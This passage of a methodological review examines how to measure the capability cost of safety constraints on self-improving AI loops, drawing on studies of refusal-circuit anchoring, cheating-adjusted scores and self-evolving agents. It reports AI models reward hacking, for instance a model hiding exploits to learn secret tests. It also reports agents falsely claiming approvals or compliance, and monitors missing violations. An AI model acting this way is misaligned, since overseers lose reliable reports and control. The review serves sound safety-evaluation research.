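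Even this comparison could credit the safety signal with a benefit that comes just from stopping early. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, monitored six loops that train models on their own output for 15 rounds. Average accuracy on a maths benchmark was 39.0% at the last round, but it was higher under two stopping rules that did not measure safety. It was 47.0% when each loop stopped after its score on held-out problems had failed to improve for two rounds, and 46.3% with a rule based on how much new information each round's data contained.

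Stopping may not have needed precise timing either. In the plainest of the six loops, accuracy peaked at round 4, and Wang and colleagues place the start of the decline at round 9. Stopping at a random round from 4 to 8 might therefore have captured most of the benefit, but they did not test this.

Revision loops may change less sharply. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had three models revise code for ten iterations. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four, while the cost rose roughly linearly. Their loop always kept the best code so far, so its score could not fall. In such a loop, a safeguard that stopped at cycle 5 would barely lower the quality score, however badly it judged safety.

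Hammar and colleagues compared an adaptive stopping rule with fixed stops after one to six iterations, and the adaptive rule gave the best balance of quality and cost in every setting. This comparison is a useful model for testing safeguards, but a fixed stop gives every task the same number of cycles. The safeguards might stop one task after 3 cycles and another after 17, so the control needs the same mix of run lengths.

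The experimenter can get this by recording when the safeguards stop each task and then shuffling those lengths among the tasks in the same domain. The shuffled arm uses the same total number of cycles, but the drift and constraint signals no longer determine which task stops when. Because the safeguards also change the prompts, a further arm should keep their feedback while ignoring their stopping decisions. Invented valid scores show how the arms would separate the effects:

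| Arm | Safeguard feedback in the prompt | When the loop stops | Valid score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | Off | Cycle 20 | 0.80 |
| Feedback only | On | Cycle 20 | 0.79 |
| Random stopping | On | Shuffled lengths | 0.82 |
| Fully safeguarded | On | When the safeguards decide | 0.81 |

The safeguards' 1-point gain between the top and bottom rows is the net of three effects. The feedback lowers the score by 1 point, stopping early raises it by 3, and using the safety signal to decide when to stop, rather than stopping at a random point, lowers it by 1. The signal may still be worth having if it prevents violations, so the same table should include violation counts. It should not use the drift index instead, because shorter loops have less opportunity to move away from the first answer.

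The random-stopping arm needs no new model runs. The experimenter can save every answer from the feedback-only arm and use the one at each shuffled stopping point, repeating the shuffle many times to see how much the result varies. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) similarly applies a stopping rule to completed training runs, and also tests it in a live run. In one replay of a completed run, stopping after three consecutive declines from the best score raised the result from 20.1% to 32.0%.

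Compute needs separate treatment because the unconstrained arm in the table runs for longer. If the safeguarded loops average eight cycles, measuring the outcome gap at equal compute requires the unconstrained score at about cycle 8, adjusted for the compute the checks use. The published results don't give the average number of cycles. *SAHOO* gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% (52 of 189) in one place and 91.5% (173 of 189) in another. The figures may use different definitions of convergence, but they suggest very different compute budgets, since most tasks could have run to the cap under the first figure and hardly any under the second.

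A full-length unconstrained run would take at most 3,780 revisions by a fairly small model. It would therefore be practical to repeat the run, which is necessary because the test has only 63 tasks per domain.

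## Self-training with no constraint, a safety penalty or protected safety circuits

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) includes the unconstrained arm that *SAHOO* lacked and two constrained arms. Its loop retrains the model's weights, so every change carries over to later rounds. The unconstrained arm trains only for task performance. In the penalty arm, the model also loses reward for answers that Beaver-Cost, a separate safety model, scores as harmful. In the anchor arm, the training penalises changes to a small set of internal features that help the model refuse harmful requests.

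Liu and colleagues call the penalty an explicit constraint, because it is based on what the model writes, and the anchor an implicit one, because it acts on the model's internal activity. Since both are applied to the same self-training loop, readers can ask whether any lost capability comes from safety itself or from how the developers imposed it.

### Two ways for a model to train itself

One of the two training algorithms is EVOL-RL, which *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced for maths problems with no answer key. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and the algorithm treats the most common final answer as correct. Solutions with that answer receive a reward between 0.5 and 1, and other valid solutions receive one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, a solution gets a higher reward if its reasoning differs from that of the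 others. Without this novelty reward, a model that trains on its own majority answer gradually stops producing alternatives, including correct ones when the majority is wrong.

The algorithm then compares each reward r with the others for the same problem:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

It makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

The other algorithm, from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), also uses no outside problems. One model alternates between proposing short coding tasks and solving them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model attempts each proposed task several times. If it solves the task in a fraction p of those attempts, the proposal earns a reward of 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in six earns 0.25. This steers the model towards proposing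 tasks it can only just solve.

Neither reward involves harmful requests, but refusals depend on the same weights that the maths and coding updates change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had already tested Absolute Zero models of 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after self-training, and found that all of them became less safe. In two 200-step runs that the paper tracked, safety declined gradually.

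### Finding and protecting the refusal features

Liu and colleagues look for the features with transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate the activity in a layer of a language model into a long list of features, few of them active at once. For each feature, they estimate how much it contributes to a refusal:

α = f × ∂ log P(refusal) / ∂f,

where f is the feature's activation. If a feature has an activation of 3, and raising it slightly increases the log-probability of refusal at a rate of 0.2 per unit, its score is 0.6. The features whose average score over harmful prompts passes a threshold form the safety circuit. Liu and colleagues traced circuits on 1,429 prompts from three datasets and kept only the features common to all three, which left 1.2% to 1.8% of the total.

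They then tested the circuit on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that they had not used to find it. Setting the circuit's features to zero in the Llama model reduced its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing equally large random sets of features moved the rate by no more than about 8 percentage points, with no trend. The circuit therefore contributes to refusals, but the model still refused about half of the requests without it, so other features must be able to produce refusals too.

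During self-training, the anchor arm runs the current model on 64 reference prompts at each step and subtracts a penalty from the training objective:

J = J_task − λ × average over prompts of Σ D_KL(f_start ‖ f_now).

The sum covers the features in the circuit, and λ sets the strength of the constraint. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. An activation is a single number, so it first has to become a distribution. The simpler of two versions in the paper's appendix treats it as the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, which reduces the divergence to

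(f_now − f_start)² / (2σ²).

With σ = 1, a feature that falls from 2.0 to 1.4 adds 0.18 to the sum, while one that falls to 0.8 adds 0.72. Small changes therefore add little to the sum, and features outside the circuit can change freely.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the anchor term stays below ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most C√ε. They don't calculate C, so the bound gives no numerical guarantee. They also assume that refusal depends mainly on the circuit, which fits poorly with the finding that half of refusals remained after the circuit was removed.

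They find the circuit once and assume that it keeps its role throughout training. *SafeEvo* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It tracked refusal circuits through the safety training of a Llama model and found that they changed gradually and that several partly overlapping circuits could support refusal. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits found by existing methods depend strongly on the dataset, though combining three datasets should reduce this problem. If refusal had moved to unprotected features during self-training and then weakened there, the anchor arm's refusal rate should have fallen. It stayed above 95% even in a run of 5,000 steps, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale.

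### Safety and capability in each arm

The safety score is the refusal rate on AdvBench. These are the results after 500 steps of EVOL-RL, in percent:

| Model | Before self-training | Unconstrained arm | Penalty arm | Anchor arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.04 | 69.85 | Smaller fall, plotted only | Above 95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.65 | 75.38 | Smaller fall, plotted only | Above 95 |
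| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.22 | 72.13 | Smaller fall, plotted only | Above 95 |

The unconstrained arm loses 23 to 29 points. The pattern with Absolute Zero is similar. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty also reduced the capability gain, while the anchor arm's gains matched those of the unconstrained arm. They show capability for these models only as plotted curves, so readers can't calculate exact outcome gaps for the main experiment from the published figures.

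Exact capability scores appear only for two additional tests, both without a penalty arm:

| Model and length of run | Unconstrained safety | Anchor safety | Unconstrained capability | Anchor capability | Outcome gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85 | 98.47 | 64.72 | 64.58 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24 | 95.81 | 45.82 | 45.37 | 0.45 |

In these two tests, the anchor preserved 29 and 35 points of safety and reduced capability by less than half a point. Without the starting capability scores, though, we can't tell how much of the gain from self-training was lost. If self-training had raised Gemma-2-9B's score by 10 points, the 0.14-point reduction would be negligible, but if it had raised the score by only half a point, the anchor would have removed more than a quarter of the gain.

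It is also unclear what the capability score measures. Liu and colleagues say it is average accuracy across benchmarks, with the evaluation settings of the original algorithms. Zhou and colleagues used five maths and science tests, on which Qwen3-8B averaged 46.0% after EVOL-RL training on a standard set of maths problems. Gemma-2-2B has about a quarter of the parameters but scores almost the same in Liu and colleagues' results. They may therefore have used easier tests or counted several attempts per problem.

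Liu and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs to support the word "matched". Suppose the capability test had 1,000 problems, and the two arms had different results on 100 of them. The difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1 point, so the 95% confidence interval around a measured gap of 0.14 points would run from about −1.8 to 2.1. Variation between training runs would widen this interval. To show that the arms match, the experimenter should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, perhaps 1 point, and then show that the whole interval lies below it.

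It is also unclear how many runs the safety figures come from. The paper reports 69.85% for both Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B, but counting refusals in a single pass over 520 prompts can't produce that figure, since 363 refusals give 69.81% and 364 give 70.00%. The scores could be averages over several passes or graded judgements, but the paper doesn't explain them.

### The overhead belongs to the method

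If the reported pattern is right, the penalty's overhead was not the unavoidable price of keeping the model safe, because the anchor kept it safer and let it learn more. For a required level of safety s, the unavoidable overhead is the smallest outcome gap among all the methods that reach it:

D_min(s) = min over methods m of D_m(s).

Any one method gives only an upper limit on this minimum, because another method might reach the same level of safety with a smaller loss of performance. A single method with a small loss is enough to show that a small loss is possible at that level of safety in that setting. The same reasoning applies to the safety tax in ordinary training.

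This conclusion depends only on the anchor and unconstrained arms, so it would hold even if Liu and colleagues had set up the penalty badly. Their broader claim that implicit constraints outperform explicit ones requires a fair test of the penalty.

The unconstrained arm's loss of safety may also depend on how the loop trains. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning on maths or coding tasks with checkable answers kept or improved their safety on five sets of harmful prompts. The paper's theoretical explanation assumes a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. In the optimal solution, training multiplies the original probability of each reasoning path by a factor proportional to exp(g/β), where g is the path's chance of success and β is the strength of the penalty. Average safety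 then changes only if successful paths tend to be more or less safe than unsuccessful ones.

That condition may fail in practice, and the two experiments differ in their models, rewards and safety measures, so Cho and colleagues' result doesn't refute the 25-point losses. But it does suggest adding an arm with a stronger penalty of this kind. EVOL-RL's default settings include a weak one, with a weight of 0.001, and Liu and colleagues say they used the original configuration, so their "unconstrained" arm was probably slightly constrained. Raising the weight would test whether protecting the model's outputs in general works as well as protecting selected features, and wouldn't require finding a circuit.

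### Equal tuning and a range of strengths

All three arms ran for 500 steps with a batch size of 32, but tuning effort was less equal. Liu and colleagues varied the anchor's weight λ on Llama-3.2-1B with EVOL-RL. The refusal rate reached about 90% at a weight of 0.5, and they chose 0.8, which brought it above 95%. They don't report the penalty's weight or any attempt to vary it.

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose that each method's capability score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of five settings will then score, on average, about 1.2 points higher than a single untuned setting, and that gap would look like an advantage of the method itself. If the best setting is chosen on the final test prompts, part of its score will also be due to chance. AdvBench is the only set of harmful prompts that Liu and colleagues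 name for measuring safety during training, so they may have chosen λ on the same prompts they used for the final score.

Giving all methods the same training settings doesn't solve this, because a learning rate that suits one method may not suit another. Zhou and colleagues are careful to describe their results for EVOL-RL and its competitors as comparisons under a shared protocol, not reproductions of separately tuned systems.

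A sweep, in which the experimenter runs each method at several strengths, makes the comparison fairer. The experimenter can then compare capability at equal safety. In this invented example, the unconstrained arm has a capability score of 60:

| Strength | Penalty: safety | Penalty: capability | Anchor: safety | Anchor: capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 82 | 59.6 | 80 | 59.8 |
| Medium | 90 | 59.0 | 90 | 59.2 |
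| High | 96 | 57.8 | 96 | 58.4 |

Running only the high penalty and the medium anchor would show the anchor 1.4 points ahead on capability. At equal safety, the anchor leads by 0.2 points at the 90% level and 0.6 at the 96% level. The sweep also shows how each method's overhead grows as the safety requirement rises. The experimenter should give both methods the same number of settings and repeated runs, and should choose between settings using prompts that are not in the final test.

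Changing the weight alone might not be enough for the penalty to match the anchor in the real experiment, where it did worse on both safety and capability. If a stronger penalty always raises safety and lowers capability, any change in weight that improves one will worsen the other. Other choices could still matter, especially the prompts. The penalty uses a safety model to score the model's answers, but Liu and colleagues don't specify which prompts those answers respond to. If the prompts are maths problems, the answers contain almost nothing harmful, and the safety scores would mostly add noise to the reward. That could slow learning without making the model much safer. The source of the anchor's 64 reference prompts is also unclear. If they included harmful requests, the anchor arm received information about refusal that the penalty arm may have lacked.

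The reported value of λ is inconsistent too. Liu and colleagues give 0.1 for the main comparison in one passage and 0.8 in another. If a weight of 0.5 produced a refusal rate of only about 90% on Llama-3.2-1B, a weight of 0.1 could hardly have kept the same model above 95%. The higher value seems more likely, and the constraint's side effects are stronger at that value.

Runs with the same number of steps can also differ in compute. Liu and colleagues claim a lower overhead for the anchor, but they support this with a formula for the number of operations, not measured running times. The formula covers extracting the features but leaves out running the model on the 64 reference prompts and calculating the gradients, which adds up to 32,000 prompt passes in a 500-step run. It also omits finding the circuit and training the transcoders, which Liu and colleagues took ready-made. The omitted compute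 may be small compared with generating 64 long solutions to every maths problem, but the compute ratio is unknown without measurements.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

The choice of safety measure may favour the anchor, because the circuit consists of features that promote refusal and the test counts refusals. Beaver-Cost instead scores whether an answer is harmful. If a user asks for a phishing email and the model replies with advice on how to recognise one, the penalty should not discourage the reply, but a refusal test might count it as a failure. The comparison would be fairer if a judge that neither arm trained against also rated the harm in each answer.

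A fall in refusals can greatly overstate the rise in harm. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent before and after it had stored lessons from earlier tasks in its memory. Its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell by 45 points, from 99.4% to 54.4%, but the success rate of those requests rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced what the test counted as a successful attack.

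Harm can also arise without a harmful request. Shao and colleagues found that a computer-use agent avoided phishing websites before self-training but clicked on them afterwards. Zhao and colleagues observed that a Llama model sometimes wrote disturbing reasoning during Absolute Zero training, even though its tasks were ordinary coding problems. AdvBench would not detect either change because it consists of direct requests for harmful help.

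A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses too much, including harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmless requests and report that the anchored model refused fewer than 18% of them at a weight of 0.8. They don't give the rates for the starting model or the unconstrained arm, although they note that the rate climbs steeply at high weights. Such refusals would barely affect maths and coding scores. If the starting model refused 4% of harmless requests and the anchored model refused 17%, the constraint would have made the model refuse another 13% of them, while the outcome gap on the capability tests could still be 0.14 points.

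## How cheating and unsafe success change the baseline's score

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and calculated its 50% time horizon in three ways from the same runs. The result was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with cheating attempts discarded, and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success (METR, 2026). The test covered a single model, without a self-improvement loop or a second arm, but anyone who compares a constrained loop with a baseline that is free to cheat has to choose between the same three scoring rules.

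### Three readings of one model

The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes having the agent attempt each of more than a hundred software tasks six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success at each task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

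| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

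The readings differ so much because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve falls to 50%. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of these tasks, so the confidence interval became very wide. METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

### The three rules applied to two arms

In a hypothetical comparison, each arm makes 100 runs. The unconstrained arm succeeds in 60 but cheats in 15 of those. The constrained arm succeeds in 48 and never cheats.

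| Rule for cheating | Unconstrained arm | Constrained arm | Outcome gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 60/100 = 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Discarded | 45/85 = 52.9% | 48% | 4.9 points |
| Failure | 45/100 = 45% | 48% | −3 points |

With so few runs, each gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so none would be convincing evidence of a difference. More runs would reduce that error, but not the 15-point spread between the top and bottom rows, which comes entirely from the scoring rule.

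The valid score, which counts cheating as failure, is the right basis for safety overhead. It may understate what the unconstrained arm can do, since an agent that took a shortcut might also have solved the task honestly. If cheating had been impossible, the arm would have succeeded in between 45 and 60 runs. To narrow this range, the experimenter would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at the US standards agency NIST, recommends closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly in the prompt, partly to make comparisons between models fairer.

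A score that counts cheating as success shows what a system can achieve when nobody enforces the rules, which matters when assessing how much damage an attacker could do with the system. In a self-improvement loop, it may also be the score the loop used to select changes. But it is a misleading measure of overhead, because it counts the 15 prohibited results as performance lost to safety.

Discarding makes sense when a task is faulty, for instance because someone left the answer in a file, and the experimenter removes that task from both arms. Discarding individual runs can bias the result, because agents don't cheat at random. Suppose that half of the tasks in the example are hard, and that all the cheating happens on those:

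| Tasks | Unconstrained: honest successes | Unconstrained: cheating | Unconstrained rate after discarding | Constrained rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 easy | 40 | 0 | 40/50 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| 50 hard | 5 | 15 | 5/35 = 14% | 8/50 = 16% |
| All 100 | 45 | 15 | 45/85 = 52.9% | 48/100 = 48% |

The unconstrained arm is no better on easy tasks and slightly worse on hard ones, yet it scores 4.9 points higher overall because discarding its cheating runs left it with fewer hard runs. Weighting the easy and hard halves equally lowers its score to 47.1% and puts it 0.9 points behind. This correction assumes that honest attempts in the 15 discarded runs would have succeeded as often as the other hard runs, which is too optimistic if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck. Reweighting also can't help where discarding leaves no runs, as happened with METR's long tasks.

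The result also depends on whether failed attempts to cheat are discarded. If 5 of the unconstrained arm's 40 failures were such attempts, discarding them too would leave 45 successes in 80 runs, or 56.3%, and the gap would grow to 8.3 points. The gaps under the other two rules would not change.

Rescoring a finished loop does not correct for what it learned while cheating was rewarded. If the loop chose its parents by raw score, it may have spent many rounds getting better at cheating. Its valid score correctly describes what it delivers, but a loop that never rewarded cheating might have learned more useful things. To separate this effect from any score lost to the constraint under study, an experimenter could add an arm that selects changes by valid score and leaves the constraint switched off. The difference between that arm and the ordinary baseline would show the effect of no longer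 rewarding cheating.

### More completed tasks, more safety failures

Agents that change themselves can also succeed unsafely without intending to cheat. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a personal assistant that handles a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it can rewrite one of three things: its instruction files, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills.

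The benchmark has 48 task sequences, one for each combination of these three surfaces with four kinds of work and four kinds of harm. In each sequence, the agent first does five ordinary tasks, receives feedback on whether it completed them, and may update itself. The experimenters then switch off updates and give it five safety tests, which it can complete without doing anything unsafe. An unevolved copy takes the same tests. Across three models, each kind of agent takes 720 tests.

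| Result | Unevolved agents | Evolved agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed tests, of 720 | 257 (35.7%) | 340 (47.2%) |
| Safety failures in those tests | 0 | 316 (43.9%) |
| Safety failures in all 3,435 candidate tests | 833 (24.3%) | 1,105 (32.2%) |

In one case, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 wrote into its instructions that it should assume the standard delegation limits when a task needed approval. When the user later asked for a status email to a vendor, the agent claimed that the internal approvals were complete.

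The zero does not mean that unevolved agents are safe, because it results from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They started with tests that the unevolved agent had passed safely, then rewrote them up to five times to find versions that only the evolved agent failed. This shows that such failures exist, but not how often they would occur in normal use. The last row also includes the rejected versions, which reduces the difference from 44 points to 8. Only the evolved agent failed 514 of these versions and only the unevolved agent failed 242, so self-modification also removed some failures. Even this larger set is not a random sample of tasks, because the same search produced it.

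It is also unclear whether the evolved agents did more acceptable work, because the totals for completions and safety failures don't show how many tests had both. The unevolved agents had no safety failures in the final tests, so all 257 of their completions were valid. The evolved agents completed 340 tests, 83 more, but they had fewer valid completions if more than 83 of the 340 included a safety failure. If failures were equally common in completed and uncompleted tests, about 149 completions would be unsafe, leaving 191 valid ones.

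These results don't measure the cost of a safety constraint, because they compare evolved agents with unevolved ones, and neither group had an added constraint on its updates. At most, the unevolved agents represent an extreme constraint that rejects every change. On these selected tests, such a constraint would have an outcome gap of 11.5 points in raw completion. Testing a constraint that blocks only harmful changes would require a separate experimental arm.

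### How ordinary improvement makes an agent less safe

Shao and colleagues found that a system became less safe when it rewrote its workflow, the sequence of steps in which it calls a language model. The system optimised this workflow for 20 rounds on short programming problems. Afterwards, it refused only 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow generated three solutions and selected one. In the case the researchers examined, it selected a complete piece of malicious code over a harmless simulation, apparently because the complete version was more detailed. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step reduced the success rate only to 77.5%.

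In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent stored its past interactions and the ratings it received. Its safety was stable until about round 60, then collapsed just after the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it associated refunds with good ratings. An evaluation that counted high ratings as success would have recorded this as an improvement. A baseline stopped at round 50 would have looked safe, although each check used only ten test queries.

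These failures don't seem to require harmful experience. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on seven models a memory of harmless web or household tasks. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the agents carried out, rose for every model on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

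A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour by itself, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the agent's memories with extra instructions of the same average length. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate on BrowserART was 38% with this padding and 51% with memories that the agent collected as it worked. The content of the memories therefore explains most of the increase. However, the padding restated the agent's instructions, which might have made the agent a little more careful.

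Three annotators examined the cases in which memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the memories contained steps for completing tasks, such as finding an object and opening it, and the agent applied them to a task it should have refused. In other cases, the memories mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. The original agent had been "safe" in these cases partly because it was not competent enough to carry out the harmful request. They made up 18% to 39% of the changes on the household benchmark, depending on the model.

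### Refusal mistaken for safety

Constrained agents can look safe in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues also tested agents after adding memories of 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones. When the agents had refused those tasks in the added memories, the attack success rate was lower than with harmless memories alone, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. Mixing refusals with successful harmful actions had the same two effects, and in the household tests its results fell between those of the two kinds of memory. This experiment is closer to a comparison of constraints than the before-and-after tests are, because only the contents of the loop's memory differ.

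An arm can halve its violations by attempting half as many tasks, without becoming more careful. Suppose the unconstrained arm attempts 100 permitted tasks, completes 60 validly, commits violations in 12 and fails at the other 28. The constrained arm refuses 50 of these tasks at random and behaves like the unconstrained arm on the rest, so it completes 30 validly and commits violations in 6. Both arms violate the rule in 12% of the tasks they attempt, so a report that gives only the fall from 12 violations to 6 would wrongly suggest that the constraint made the system more careful.

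The valid score shows the lost work, but it cannot replace the violation count, because refusals and violations both score zero. An arm with 60 valid completions and 40 refusals has the same valid score as one with 60 valid completions and 40 leaked passwords. The experimenter therefore needs at least three numbers for permitted tasks: valid completions, violations, and refused or skipped work. Tasks that the agent should refuse belong in a separate test, where refusing is the correct result.

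Skipped work is harder to spot than an open refusal, because an agent may leave out the difficult part of a task and report that it has finished. The judge in *Workerville* (2026), a study of how agents behave in organisations, penalises an agent for silently omitting part of the core task or falsely claiming to have completed it. It does not penalise a shortfall that results from a genuine inability, a required approval, or a justified refusal, provided that the agent reports the refusal honestly and completes the remaining safe work.

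Monitoring can also block permitted work. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and flags responses likely to cause harm. On 192 responses from Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. An operator who withheld every flagged response would prevent 56 failures but lose any of the 11 safe responses that had completed their task.

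### Violations that nobody detects

All these counts depend on finding the violations. A missed one leaves an unsafe success in the valid score, and this usually favours the unconstrained arm because it has more violations to miss. If M is the percentage of runs that succeed through a violation and r is the share of those that the evaluator detects, then

measured gap = true gap + M_u(1 − r_u) − M_c(1 − r_c),

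where u and c stand for the unconstrained and constrained arms. In the earlier example, M_u is 15 and M_c is zero. An evaluator that detects 80% of the cheating misses three cases, so the baseline's valid score appears to be 48% and the gap changes from −3 points to zero. If the evaluator detects nothing, the gap is 12 points, exactly as if cheating were allowed.

False alarms matter less in this example, because they lower both scores. If the evaluator also rejected 5% of honest successes, the gap would change by only 0.15 points. The error can reverse direction if the constraint makes violations harder to see. Suppose that the constrained arm succeeded through violations in 10% of its runs and the evaluator found only a fifth of them. The evaluator would then miss eight cases in the constrained arm and three in the baseline, so the measured gap would be 5 points too low.

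Reading a few transcripts is unlikely to be enough. If an agent cheats in 2% of its runs, a random sample of 30 transcripts has about a 55% chance of containing no cheating. CAISI, which warns that spot checks can miss infrequent cheating, built a tool that uses a language model to search its evaluation logs. The tool found several cases in old data from tests run for other purposes, and human reviewers confirmed them. METR combines automatic searches with manual flagging, and several people check the flagged runs before METR changes a score.

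An agent's own account is an unreliable way to find violations. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule violations in realistic office work, examined the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases. The six models with the most violations each disclosed them in 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 examined runs, while the other six each disclosed them in most of theirs. If the two arms of a loop differ in the same way, relying on their reports would miss more violations in the arm that commits more.

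The evaluator's accuracy should therefore appear alongside the scores. Das and colleagues compared their safety judge with human labels on 70 responses. The judge found every failure and raised two false alarms, for a precision of 92%. That implies only 23 real failures, and a judge that misses 12% of failures would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 23. The human check should also cover both arms in later rounds, because a loop that rejects every change where the judge detects cheating may keep those where it can't.

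## Matching compute: tests of code-evolving systems against simple search

Even if an evaluator catches every violation, a comparison between two arms can mislead if one had more compute. Research on code evolution shows how much this can matter. In code evolution, a language model writes a program, a test scores it, and the model writes new versions based on earlier ones, much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares several such systems with two much simpler searches on similar budgets. A comparison of a constrained loop with its baseline has to solve the same budgeting problems, although the study itself has no safety constraint.

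### Two simple searches

One of the simple searches, independent random sampling, gives a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the program with the best score. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, works in generations. On the maths problems, it generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and generates 20 more. After ten generations it starts over. Neither search favours high-scoring programs as parents.

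| Tasks | Budget for each method | Established system | Independent sampling did at least as well on | Sequential sampling did at least as well on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding better mathematical bounds | $20 of model use | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours on one graphics processor | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

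The first row includes two problems on which all three methods reached the same value. Excluding those ties, sequential sampling won on four problems and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per maths problem because running all three methods cost over $70 each time. A second run might have changed some results. The study gives good evidence that simple search is competitive, but weaker evidence that it is better.

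Simple search doesn't always do well. Independent sampling lost eight of the ten machine-learning competitions, even with an added step that debugged each program until it ran.

Other studies with matched budgets also have conflicting results. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that two methods of repeated revision did worse than repeated sampling when both used the same number of tokens, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a search that built on earlier results beat independent sampling at equal numbers of ideas, from its second batch of 80 ideas onwards.

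A comparison at equal spending is also unfair if the prompts differ. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints. The system found its developers' best packing in all three runs with the hints, but in one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both simple searches perform worse. The two arms of a safety comparison should therefore share a prompt, apart from any wording the constraint requires.

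Simple search can also serve as a third arm of the comparison. In a hypothetical example, the unconstrained loop scores 60 points, the constrained loop 54, and independent sampling under the same safety rule 57, all for the same money. An operator who needs the rule can switch to sampling and lose 3 points instead of 6.

### Choosing a winner from noisy scores

Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for agent designs, which are programs that decide how to call a language model to answer a question. The questions came from AIME, a maths competition. Each search scored its designs on the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts per question, then tested its best design on the 2025 questions. Independent sampling evaluated 50 designs, ShinkaEvolve about 60, and a third system, ADAS, up to 90.

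All the searches chose designs that did worse on the 2025 questions than a simple majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer from five or ten attempts at each question. Between the two years, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for the chosen designs but only about 5 for the majority vote. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the 5 points that both lost. The rest of the chosen designs' drop probably came from the way the searches selected them.

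A search that keeps the highest-scoring design favours lucky designs as well as good ones. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 attempts at each question to reduce the standard deviation of a score to half a point. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. The highest score among 50 equally good designs would then be about 5 points too high on average, which is close to the extra loss.

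When the researchers retested the chosen designs with ten attempts per question, independent sampling's apparent lead disappeared: ShinkaEvolve's design beat the one from independent sampling with a probability of 0.49. A safety comparison therefore needs more than one run of each arm to declare a winner, especially if the loop also used the winning score to choose its final agent. Retesting that agent gives a better estimate of its ability, but doesn't show what a second run of the search would have found.

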